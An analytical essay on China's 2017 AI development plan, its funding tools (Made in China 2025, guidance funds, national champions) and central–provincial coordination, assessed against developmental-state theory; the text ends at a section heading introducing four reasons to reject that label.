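# China's 2017 AI plan and the developmental state model

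## What is a developmental state, and what did China's 2017 AI plan promise?

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets goals for Chinese artificial intelligence in three steps, the last of which is to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It is an example of industrial policy, meaning state action to make chosen industries grow or advance, which East Asian governments have long used. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised within a few decades of the Second World War, and their governments steered much of the process. Political economists call a state that succeeds in steering such rapid industrialisation a developmental state. Whether China is one bears on how far Beijing can steer its AI firms, and towards what goals.

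### The developmental state

The idea of the developmental state comes from work on Japan. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Chalmers Johnson (1982) traced Japanese industrial policy from 1925 to 1975 and concluded that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was essential to explaining both the speed and the form of the country's growth. He placed the Japanese state between the communist command economies, where officials allocated nearly everything, and the Western market economies, whose governments struggled to push their own priorities into the market. Earlier writers had either condemned the Japanese state as overbearing or dismissed it as a helper of big business. MITI's officials decided which industries Japan ought to be in, then used credit, licences and a good deal of persuasion to move private firms into them. Such a body is usually called a pilot agency. Johnson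 acknowledged that other agencies mattered too and that the state did not always get its way.

A firm can take cheap credit and still not improve. Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), a study of South Korea, gave the best-known account of how a government might prevent this. Korean officials lent cheaply to favoured firms but set performance conditions, above all export targets. Because the government controlled the banks, it could cut off a firm that missed them. Exports were a good test because foreign customers had no reason to buy from a firm just because the Korean government favoured it. Many poor countries subsidised industry after the war, and Amsden thought Korea did better because it required firms to perform in return.

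Whenever an industry that officials backed does well, the officials may have changed what firms invested in, or they may have backed what the firms were going to do anyway. Robert Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990), a study of Taiwan, called the first leading the market and the second following it. Wade argued that Taiwan's government had led the market enough to make a difference.

Officials who steer an industry need to know a lot about it, but the people who know most are the owners, who also want favours. In 1995, Peter Evans called the solution to this problem "embedded autonomy". As Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) summarise the argument in *The State and Capitalism in China*, a capable bureaucracy recruits on merit, is cohesive and keeps its distance from private interests, while close ties to business supply the information that good policy needs. Officials without that distance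 end up serving business interests.

These books differ in emphasis, and none offers a checklist. But five features run through them, each of which an observer can look for in a real country:

1. The state puts economic growth ahead of its other aims.
2. A pilot agency directs industrial policy.
3. Officials have close ties to business and remain independent of it.
4. The firms that officials steer are mostly private.
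5. The state withdraws support from firms that fail to perform.

The classic cases do not fit perfectly. Taiwan, for example, had a large state-owned sector in heavy industry, which fits poorly with the fourth feature. Nobody has settled how many of the five features a country may lack before the label stops being useful.

State capitalism is a market economy in which the state keeps a dominant role, chiefly by owning or controlling firms in strategic sectors. A developmental state steers firms that it mostly does not own, which is why Pearson and colleagues do not count post-war Japan and Korea as state capitalist. They count Singapore, with its government-linked corporations and sovereign wealth funds, as both.

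### What the State Council wrote in 2017

The plan begins by assessing China's position in AI. In the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, the State Council ranks China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claims a lead in voice and visual recognition. It gives a longer list of weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. The plan's stated purpose is to strengthen both the economy and national security, and it describes AI as a "new engine" of growth and a field of competition between states.

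The three steps each pair a technical aim with two targets for industrial scale, alongside a timetable for laws and ethical norms.

| Year | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
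| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The core AI industry is the official category for firms whose main business is AI. The plan's targets for it imply growth of a little over 20% a year for a decade, which is fast but not extraordinary for a young industry. The targets for related industries are about seven to twelve times as large. The State Council evidently expected most of the economic gain to come from factories, hospitals, farms and cities that use AI, and much less from the companies that sell it.

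Two of the plan's four basic principles are in tension over whether companies or the state should lead. Under "Market-Dominant", companies choose the technical route and take the lead on product standards, while government keeps to tasks such as planning, policy support and regulation. Under "Systems Layout", the State Council invokes the socialist system's advantage in being able to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", an old phrase in Chinese politics that usually refers to large state-run projects.

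The two principles can be reconciled because the plan applies them to different kinds of work. Concentration of forces applies mainly to research. The State Council set up a "1 + N" programme, in which the "1" is a new scientific megaproject on basic theory and shared technologies and the "N" is the existing national research schemes, from chips to brain science, which are to support it. Companies are responsible for making and selling products. This division of labour resembles Japan's in the 1960s.

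The plan puts a leading small group for science and technology reform, a high-level coordinating committee, in charge of overall planning. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the major research projects with other departments and houses a new AI Plan Implementation Office. This office is the closest thing in the plan to a pilot agency, but it sits inside one ministry, below the committee and alongside other ministries that had their own plans.

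The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan within five months of the State Council's plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents it as one of several documents that filled in the State Council's outline. It also served Made in China 2025, the earlier programme for advanced manufacturing. The action plan is far more specific than its parent, and engineers can measure whether they have met its targets, which they can't do with a goal like "world-leading". By 2020, face recognition in complex moving scenes should detect more than 97% of faces and identify more than 90% correctly. Chinese speech recognition should reach an average accuracy of 96%. Chips for running neural networks in the cloud should perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and more than one trillion for each watt of power.

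The funding section of the 2017 plan doesn't specify any amount of money. The State Council told officials to use existing funds first, then to draw in angel investors, venture capital, start-up funds and the capital markets, with public money guiding investment and the market playing the dominant role. Small firms and start-ups get tax incentives, and firms can deduct research costs. Information on what the plan cost has to come from ministry budgets, local spending and guidance funds, which are government-backed investment funds meant to attract other capital.

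Performance conditions like Korea's are also hard to find in the plan. Its sections on funding and implementation set no test that a company must pass to keep a tax break or a subsidy, though the plan does provide for annual and mid-term evaluations of its own progress and regular assessment of the big research projects. Local governments and ministries may have set tests for companies later, but the State Council did not require them to.

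### Where the targets stand

By the official count, China's core AI industry passed its 2030 target five years early. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put its value at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with more than 6,200 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and a fifth above the 2030 target.

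This comparison is only a rough guide, because the boundary of the core industry is loose. The industry might include makers of humanoid robots, cloud companies that rent out chips, or camera firms whose products now recognise faces, and the ministry that announces the total is also responsible for making the industry grow. Modern large language models arrived after July 2017, so the State Council set its target with speech recognition, drones and driverless cars in mind, while officials now compare that target with a figure that includes chatbots and software agents. Li's announcement, as Xinhua reported it, gave no total for related industries, where the 2025 target was 5 trillion yuan and where the State Council had expected most of the gain.

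Wade's problem also applies here. AI grew very fast almost everywhere after 2022, in countries with or without a plan. If China's AI industry exceeded its target, the reason may be the plan, or it may be a worldwide boom in which Chinese firms would have grown anyway.

The technical aim is easier to judge, because outsiders test the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Results from 2026 fall inside that range. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On cyber tasks, it matched a model from February. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek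 V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

Chinese state media are more optimistic. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. This figure and the others can both be right, because test scores converge as models approach the top of the test, so a model can score 3% lower and still be half a year behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of US export controls, domestic chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

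China is furthest behind in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around its buildings to work out how much heat the units could remove, and hence how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei campus.

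Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have roughly an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* data page projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has now. One site can't represent a whole country, but Huawei also appears to be far behind in chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls block the most important ways to scale up.

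China has probably met the plan's modest 2025 aim, that some of its technologies and applications should lead the world. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, when it was released. Li said that China ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the past year. China is further from the 2030 aim of being the primary innovation centre. It is a close second in models but a distant second in computing power, and the State Council had already listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017.

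### AI+ and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council has not replaced the 2017 plan, but two newer documents now serve much of its purpose. The first is the "AI+" policy, which the State Council dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the policy went to every provincial government and ministry. The policy covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, it aims for new-generation AI applications such as smart devices and software agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

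This develops a part of the 2017 plan that was only implied by its yuan targets for related industries, and it puts more weight on use than on sales. Ministries have begun to turn it into more specific plans, as they did the first time. The manufacturing plan, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The policy also combines public and private money again. Geopolitechs notes in a brief that it gives state capital a role and encourages patient private investors.

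Some analysts think the emphasis on adoption misleads foreign readers. Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, has been a goal since 2017, when the State Council listed mathematical models of general AI among its research topics. He also cites Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's uncharted zones and a second Politburo session in April 2025, and he thinks AI+ merged frontier research and wide adoption into one programme. The continuity is well documented, but his claim that AI+ made general intelligence a national benchmark is less well supported. He infers it from the policy's references to agents and foundation models, while the numbers in the policy measure adoption. The government could still want both and set targets only for the one it knows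 how to measure.

The second document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, the year of the 2017 plan's last step. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that it promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI, quantum technology and other frontier fields. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said the plan puts more emphasis than its predecessor on combining digital technology with AI, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce counted more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

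The mood among Chinese planners has also changed. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years earlier they still talked of catching up and not falling too far behind the United States. MITI and its Korean and Taiwanese counterparts were built for catching up, and they could look abroad to see which industries to enter next. China intends to lead by 2030, so it has less to copy.

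## How does the state put money and influence into AI firms?

The 2017 plan had no budget, but officials already had Made in China 2025, an advanced manufacturing programme launched two years earlier, and guidance funds, which local governments had by then set up on a huge scale. From 2017, the science ministry also kept a list of favoured AI companies.

### Made in China 2025

The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) describes Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and highly dependent on foreign countries for core technologies. The programme covers ten sectors: next-generation information technology, machine tools and robotics, aerospace, ocean engineering and high-tech ships, railway equipment, electric and fuel-saving vehicles, power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and advanced drugs and medical devices. AI is not a separate sector, but next-generation information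 technology includes the chips that AI needs.

The domestic-content goals of Made in China 2025 drew most of the opposition abroad. By 2025, China was to supply 70% of its own core components and key basic materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), the programme also set domestic market-share targets for Chinese firms to reach between 2025 and 2030, such as 70% for industrial robots, 80% for electric vehicles and over 90% for farm machinery. The United States responded with tariffs in 2018. Chinese officials soon stopped using the programme's name but kept the policy.

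Officials had many tools, including grants, cheap loans, tax breaks, public procurement and pressure on foreign companies to move production to China. The mix changed over time. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, shows that average grants to listed companies grew by 80% between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy. It also shows that companies outside the ten Made in China 2025 sectors gained at least as much as those inside. Tax breaks for innovation grew much faster, by almost 29% a year from 2018 to 2022. State investment through guidance funds rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020.

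The effect of all this on the companies is hard to measure because the government never published a list of beneficiaries. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, looked through nearly 286,000 subsidy records from listed companies and found only 109 that named the programme, so they searched annual reports for the phrase "Made in China 2025" instead. Of 3,486 listed companies, 1,120 mentioned it between 2015 and 2018, and Branstetter and Li treated the manufacturers among them as beneficiaries. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compared how much each beneficiary changed after it first mentioned the programme with how much manufacturers that never mentioned it changed over the same years. This method cancels out fixed differences between the two groups and any shock that affected both equally.

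In this first version, beneficiaries received more subsidies for innovation but did not spend more on research. The published version of 2024, which covers 1,657 manufacturers, revises the second result. SCCEI's *Has “Made in China 2025” Caused China’s Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, explains that beneficiaries raised their research spending relative to sales but showed no clear gain in patents or productivity. Their total subsidies did not rise faster than other companies', so officials seem to have relabelled support more than they expanded it. The beneficiaries were also larger and more productive before the programme began, so officials were, in Wade's terms, at least partly following the market.

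This is fairly good evidence that the label made little difference to a listed company. It is weaker evidence against industrial policy as a whole, because the comparison companies also received subsidies and the method detects no effect if a whole industry improves together. The main results also stop in 2018, after at most four years. Rhodium Group looked at industries over a decade and found that newer Chinese companies took market share from established foreign ones in every sector it examined, although local governments wasted a lot of money on duplicate projects. Its analysis doesn't show how much market share the Chinese companies would have gained anyway.

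The programme reached small companies mainly through bank loans. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small technology companies on a national exchange for young firms. Those in the targeted industries took out more bank loans but received no significant increase in direct subsidies. Companies normally innovate more when their mix of capital and labour suits their region, and a one-standard-deviation better fit was associated with about 9% more patent applications. In the targeted industries, this link nearly disappeared in 2015 and 2016, probably because banks lent to companies for being in the right sector, whatever their region. This effect faded from 2017.

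### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds existed before Made in China 2025, but they multiplied after 2014. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) links the boom to a 2014 amendment of the Budget Law. The amendment made it harder for local governments to borrow off the books, and a later notice stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates. Local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they began buying shares in companies instead of giving them grants.

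A city that wants a robotics industry might set up a fund with a target of 1 billion yuan, put in 200 million from its own budget, and seek the other 800 million from outside investors. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, found that most such funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money from outside investors. Much of this money, which officials call "social capital", comes from state-owned companies and state banks rather than private investors. To attract outside investors, the city may give up its own interest payments or agree to cover their losses.

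The city then appoints a manager to choose the investments. This can be a professional investment firm, a state-owned investment company or a body that the city created, and officials often keep a say in the decisions. The city also sets conditions, such as backing only robot makers or investing half of the money locally. The manager can buy shares in companies directly or put money into smaller funds, called sub-funds, whose own managers pick the companies. Some years later the fund sells its shares, ideally after a company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it, and the investors divide the proceeds.

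The largest recent example is the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, launched with the finance ministry on 26 December 2025. Zhu (2025) reported in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* that the central government is providing 100 billion yuan and hopes to reach 1 trillion, which would require nine yuan from elsewhere for each yuan of central money. A national company invests in three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangdong. The regional funds invest in sub-funds, and officials expect there to be more than 600 of these. By the launch, the regional funds had formed 49 sub-funds and chosen 27 projects.

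The national venture capital guidance fund will run for 20 years, investing for the first ten and exiting its investments over the next ten. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), at least 70% of the money must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies. Its target fields include AI, chips, quantum technology and biomedicine. Companies do not have to bring investment back to a particular place, and the finance ministry says it will judge the fund on policy results and compliance, not on the profit or loss of a single project. These terms look like a response to complaints about earlier funds.

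### What the funds have achieved

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of public money in Chinese AI. They compiled data on 1,863 government venture funds and compared them with private ones. Most government money passes through other funds first, so they traced it through up to four layers of ownership until they had linked more than 90% of it to companies. By their count, the government funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. They also give this figure as the funds' total capital, so some of it may not have reached companies by then. AI firms received $184 billion. The researchers defined AI firms broadly, counting any company whose registered business included a keyword such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation". Of the 1.4 million companies that met this definition, 9,623 received government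 venture money.

Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread across the country in roughly the same pattern as AI firms. Government funds also backed companies that looked weaker, which had produced about a third as much AI software as privately backed companies at the time of investment. But by the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their software output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed ones.

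A company that starts small can grow faster than a larger one and still produce less. For example, a government-backed company that grows by 500% from two software products ends up with 12, while a privately backed one that grows by 300% from six ends up with 24. Beraja and colleagues found that privately backed companies were still ahead in total output. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality.

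Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private venture money, about 71% received the government money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when public money had come through a sub-fund. This suggests that private investors were responding more to the government fund's choice of company than to the money it provided. However, the other 5,508 companies that government funds backed, more than half of the total, had no recorded private venture investment.

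None of this shows that government money made the companies grow. Officials may have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway. They may also have known which companies would benefit from the next policy, which would have given private investors good reason to follow them regardless of the companies' quality. Beraja and colleagues present their results as descriptive and say that nobody yet knows whether the innovation was worth the money.

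The Budget Law offers a better test of cause, because it came from Beijing and affected some cities more than others. Cheng and colleagues compared cities that had relied heavily on subsidies before 2014 with cities that had relied on them less. Each extra percentage point in a city's old subsidy rate led to 0.4% more government venture investment after the reform. In the cities that had relied more on subsidies, private venture investment and patents also rose, but fewer new companies opened. The rise in private investment supports the idea that government funds attract private money. But the same cities also lost subsidies, which could have had separate effects, and the study covers all industries, with no separate result for AI.

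Older evidence on how officials ran these funds is much less favorable. Luong and colleagues counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, of which they had raised 4.76 trillion. Much of the money then sat idle or was misdirected. Auditors in Shandong province found that nearly 2 billion yuan had gone into loans and asset management products. In Dalian, 11 of the 15 projects that one sub-fund backed fell short of expectations, and eight were in court. Officials had set up funds to support young companies, but in a 2018 count, only 6% of guidance fund investments were at the seed stage and 19% at the start-up stage.

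Guidance funds were doing no better by the end of 2021, according to Zero2IPO, a Chinese firm that tracks venture capital. Only 26% had reached their fundraising target, and about two-thirds had no recorded investments. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, since Zero2IPO relies largely on public disclosures and misses some deals that appear in company registers. But some funds did sit idle. In 2016, the city of Guiyang, in the poor province of Guizhou, helped set up a big data fund that was supposed to attract at least 100 billion yuan. The provincial leader behind the strategy moved to another post the next year, and by 2021 the fund had no recorded investments.

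The system can move a great deal of money even if most guidance funds are useless, because a few large funds move most of it. Luong and colleagues thought guidance funds, despite their faults, were very likely better than cash handouts. A professional manager with money at stake has at least some reason to turn down a bad company.

In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang defends the waste as part of how the policy works. The argument starts with the collapse of other funding. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 55% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but about 20% in 2023, and private fundraising also slumped. In 2024, state-owned capital provided 82% of new commitments to venture funds. Beijing has since added more, including a 60 billion yuan AI fund that two ministries set up in January 2025.

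Wang argues that only those at the top are patient with this money. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Private fund managers protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back an investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a date for listing on the stock market. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. These clauses are a harsh performance condition of a sort, but a Chinese start-up mostly has to convince the next investor, whereas Korean officials made firms prove themselves to foreign customers.

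As a result, companies crowd into the same fields. By mid-2023, China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. After the industry ministry endorsed humanoid robots in November 2023, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. One of the winners, Unitree Robotics, raised money from state-backed funds in Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai as well as from Tencent and Alibaba, and later filed to list at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered over two years.

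In Wang's view, investors lose money in this process but the country may still gain. When too many companies compete for the same customers, they cut prices, and cheap AI spreads through the economy, which is what Beijing wants. The survivors then look for customers abroad. Electric vehicles followed this path. About 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and some 400 later closed. The price wars left the remaining carmakers with costs low enough to compete abroad. BYD, which is much older than those ventures, overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, the price war among model developers cut the cost of using their models by more than 90%.

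Wang is right that a bad investment can be good policy, but the comparison with cars is weaker. Prices for AI models have fallen steeply outside China too, so state money can't fully explain the drop. Some of the waste also undermines the policy's goal. Wang reports that many new data centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30% of capacity, even though computing power is China's main weakness in AI.

### The AI national champions

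Between 2017 and 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 companies as AI national champions and gave each a field to lead, such as self-driving vehicles for Baidu and speech for iFlytek. The ministry asked each champion to set up an "open innovation platform" in its field so that smaller companies and researchers could build on its technology. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that champions receive state investment, easier treatment from regulators and partnerships with public bodies in return.

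Cheng and Lim went through annual reports and other disclosures to find out how much of each company the state owned in December 2024.

| Company | Named | Field | State equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 2017 | City management | 0 |
| Baidu | 2017 | Self-driving vehicles | 0 |
| Tencent | 2017 | Medical imaging | 0 |
| iFlytek | 2017 | Speech | 13.25% |
| SenseTime | 2018 | Intelligent vision | 0 |
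| Yitu | 2019 | Visual computing | 23.72% |
| Mininglamp | 2019 | Marketing | 0 |
| Huawei | 2019 | Basic software and hardware | 0 |
| Ping An | 2019 | Financial inclusion | 13.43% |
| Hikvision | 2019 | Video perception | 41.6% |
| JD.com | 2019 | Supply chains | 0 |
| Megvii | 2019 | Visual perception | 0 |
| Qihoo 360 | 2019 | Security | 0.56% |
| TAL Education | 2019 | Education | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 2019 | Home automation | 0 |

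State equity in the 15 champions averages 6.17%, but ten of them have none. Without Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, the average falls to 3.6%. (Cheng and Lim count only three companies with state equity in their discussion, but the 6.17% average is right only if all five are included.) The state does not own a majority of any champion, though Cheng and Lim class Hikvision, iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders.

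A small stake can still give a state investor a say in a firm's strategy. When a subsidiary of the state-owned China Mobile bought a stake in iFlytek, the agreement gave it a board seat and a place on a new strategy committee, which advises on major investments and research priorities. China Mobile's side promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state investment company sits on the board and on its strategy and investment committee. The company says it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions in 2024. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign that the members have real influence, but it could also mean that they rarely suggested anything management disliked.

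Golden shares give the state more influence for less money. A state body buys a stake of around 1% that carries special rights, typically a board seat or a veto over decisions such as senior appointments. The Communist Party proposed golden shares in 2013 for reorganising state media companies, and officials have since extended them to private technology companies. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator controls, has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba and has also invested in Unitree. Cheng and Lim's ownership figures cover only the listed parent company or, where there is none, the main operating company. They can therefore show zero state equity in Tencent even though a state fund holds a golden share in one of its subsidiaries.

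The founders Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of JD.com have all held posts in national political bodies, either the legislature or the advisory conference that meets alongside it. This is normal for big business in China. Cheng and Lim cite an earlier study of the 100 largest private companies, which found only five whose founder or controller had no formal ties to the party-state. Such posts let officials monitor founders, but they also give founders access to officials, and it isn't obvious who gains more.

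Cheng and Lim conclude that the state prefers influence to control, partly because private managers move faster and partly because a company with little state ownership attracts less suspicion abroad. Low state ownership doesn't always protect a company abroad, though. Their data show no state equity in Huawei, yet the US has restricted exports to it since 2019. Their account of how officials could influence a company is convincing, but it doesn't show how often officials do so. That would take a case where a company changed its plans because a state director objected, and companies have little reason to publish such cases.

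The list of champions has turned out to be a poor guide to who would lead in AI. Wang names eight Chinese model developers that are now finding customers abroad, and only two were champions: Alibaba, for city management, and Tencent, for medical imaging. The other six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, ByteDance and StepFun. The ministry chose its fields before anyone knew that language models would matter so much, so the omissions are understandable. Wang reports that state investors have since led some of the sector's largest funding rounds, but they seem to be following the market more than leading it.

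## Is China a developmental state or another kind of state capitalism?

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) directed the country's industrial policy. In China, much of the public money for AI passes through provincial and city governments, which compete with one another for the same companies. The more these governments follow their own interests, the less China's AI policy resembles Japan's industrial policy under MITI.

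### Beijing and the provinces

Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the central government's 2017 plan took up projects which local governments had already started, whereas many foreign analysts have read it as an order from the top. Ten provinces (a term that here includes cities of provincial rank, such as Shanghai) issued 11 AI plans in 2015, and seven issued another nine in 2016. That made 20 plans from 14 provinces before the State Council published its own in July 2017. All 14 issued more afterwards, but many of these were old plans with small changes. Local officials presented them as a response to Beijing's call, which helped them get central support for what they were doing anyway.

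The order of events doesn't prove that the provinces led, because some may have been responding to earlier documents from Beijing. The central government issued both Made in China 2025 and the Internet Plus Action Plan in 2015. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* identifies Internet Plus as the first long-term central plan to name AI as an emerging growth sector. One of Zeng's examples, a Guangdong plan for intelligent manufacturing announced in February 2016, is very close in subject to Made in China 2025.

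The provinces' targets are better evidence of poor coordination. For the core industry, they add up to far more than the national target, even though at most about half of the 31 provinces published any. If Beijing had divided the national target among the provinces, the two figures would be roughly equal.

| Target, in billion yuan | State Council | Provinces, as Zeng counts | Provinces, as Khanal and colleagues count |
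|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry, 2020 | 150 | 344 | 432 |
| Related industries, 2020 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,958 |
| Core AI industry, 2025 | 400 | – | 704 |
| Related industries, 2025 | 5,000 | – | 4,670 |

Zeng's total of 344 billion yuan covers only 11 provinces, and two of them, Shanghai and Sichuan, would have met the national target by themselves. Khanal and colleagues get a higher total partly because they estimated figures for provinces that had set targets for other years. Zeng thought the provincial targets quite unrealistic, since one industry report had put the core industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019. But by the official count, the core industry reached 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, well above the provinces' combined target for that year. Either the targets were less inflated than they looked, or the definition of the industry was broadened to fit them.

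The central government was divided too. Zeng names four agencies that fought for control of AI policy: the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. When the State Council put the AI Plan Implementation Office inside the science ministry, that ministry gained influence over research that other bodies had steered.

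Khanal and colleagues looked at what the provinces wanted from AI. Terms for international competition and national competitiveness appear 14 times in the State Council's plan, but only 11 times in all the provincial plans together. Terms for national security appear eight times in the State Council's plan and four times in the provincial plans. Anhui's plan does discuss competition, but with other Chinese provinces, and gives this as a main reason for having a plan. The provinces also wrote a lot about applications and much less about basic theory, which the State Council had listed among China's main weaknesses.

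Provinces responded to the central plan at very different speeds. Jiangxi, a fairly poor province, issued its own plan within three months. The city of Beijing, which already led the country in AI, waited until May 2023, and seven provinces still had no long-term AI plan by then. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some weaker provinces copied the central plan to show loyalty, while richer ones took longer to write plans that suited them.

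Word counts can mislead here. A province has no army or foreign policy, so it has little reason to discuss either in an industrial plan. A factory that Anhui builds to get ahead of its neighbours still adds to China's capacity. The provinces' lack of interest in basic research matters more, because it leaves the central government to fund and direct it.

Local governments have since found new ways to compete. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes cities bidding against each other with computing vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60% of what an AI company spends on renting computing power. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) adds that provinces sometimes back companies based in other provinces, and concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much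 as state direction does.

In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that provinces were developing the same industries. After mentioning AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, he asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

Wang reported that many new data centres ran at 20 to 30% of capacity, but official figures for 2026 suggest that less computing power is going to waste. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) reports that computing facilities nationwide ran at 71.4% of capacity, though this average includes older facilities, and new ones may still be idle. China's computing capacity for AI rose by 177% in a year, to 2,185 exaflops at the end of June. (One exaflop is a quintillion operations a second.) Small places also continue to build AI computing centres. Lichuan, a city in the mountains of Hubei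 province, has one with about one fifteen-thousandth of the national capacity.

The provinces' output figures, like their targets, are hard to add up. Shanghai's 394 larger AI companies produced over 637 billion yuan in 2025, and Guangdong put its core AI industry at more than 300 billion. Together these would make up over three-quarters of the national total, without counting Beijing, where Baidu, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are based. Shanghai probably includes a lot of output that the industry ministry leaves out. Beijing's claim to lead rests more on its number of models. By late July 2026, its developers had completed official filings for 259 large models, compared with 169 in Shanghai at the end of June.

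### Four reasons to reject the label

Pearson and colleagues accept that China resembles Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in some ways, including a late industrialiser's urgency and heavy use of industrial policy. But they don't consider it a developmental state, for four reasons. These reasons concern the Chinese economy as a whole, and some apply to AI much better than others.

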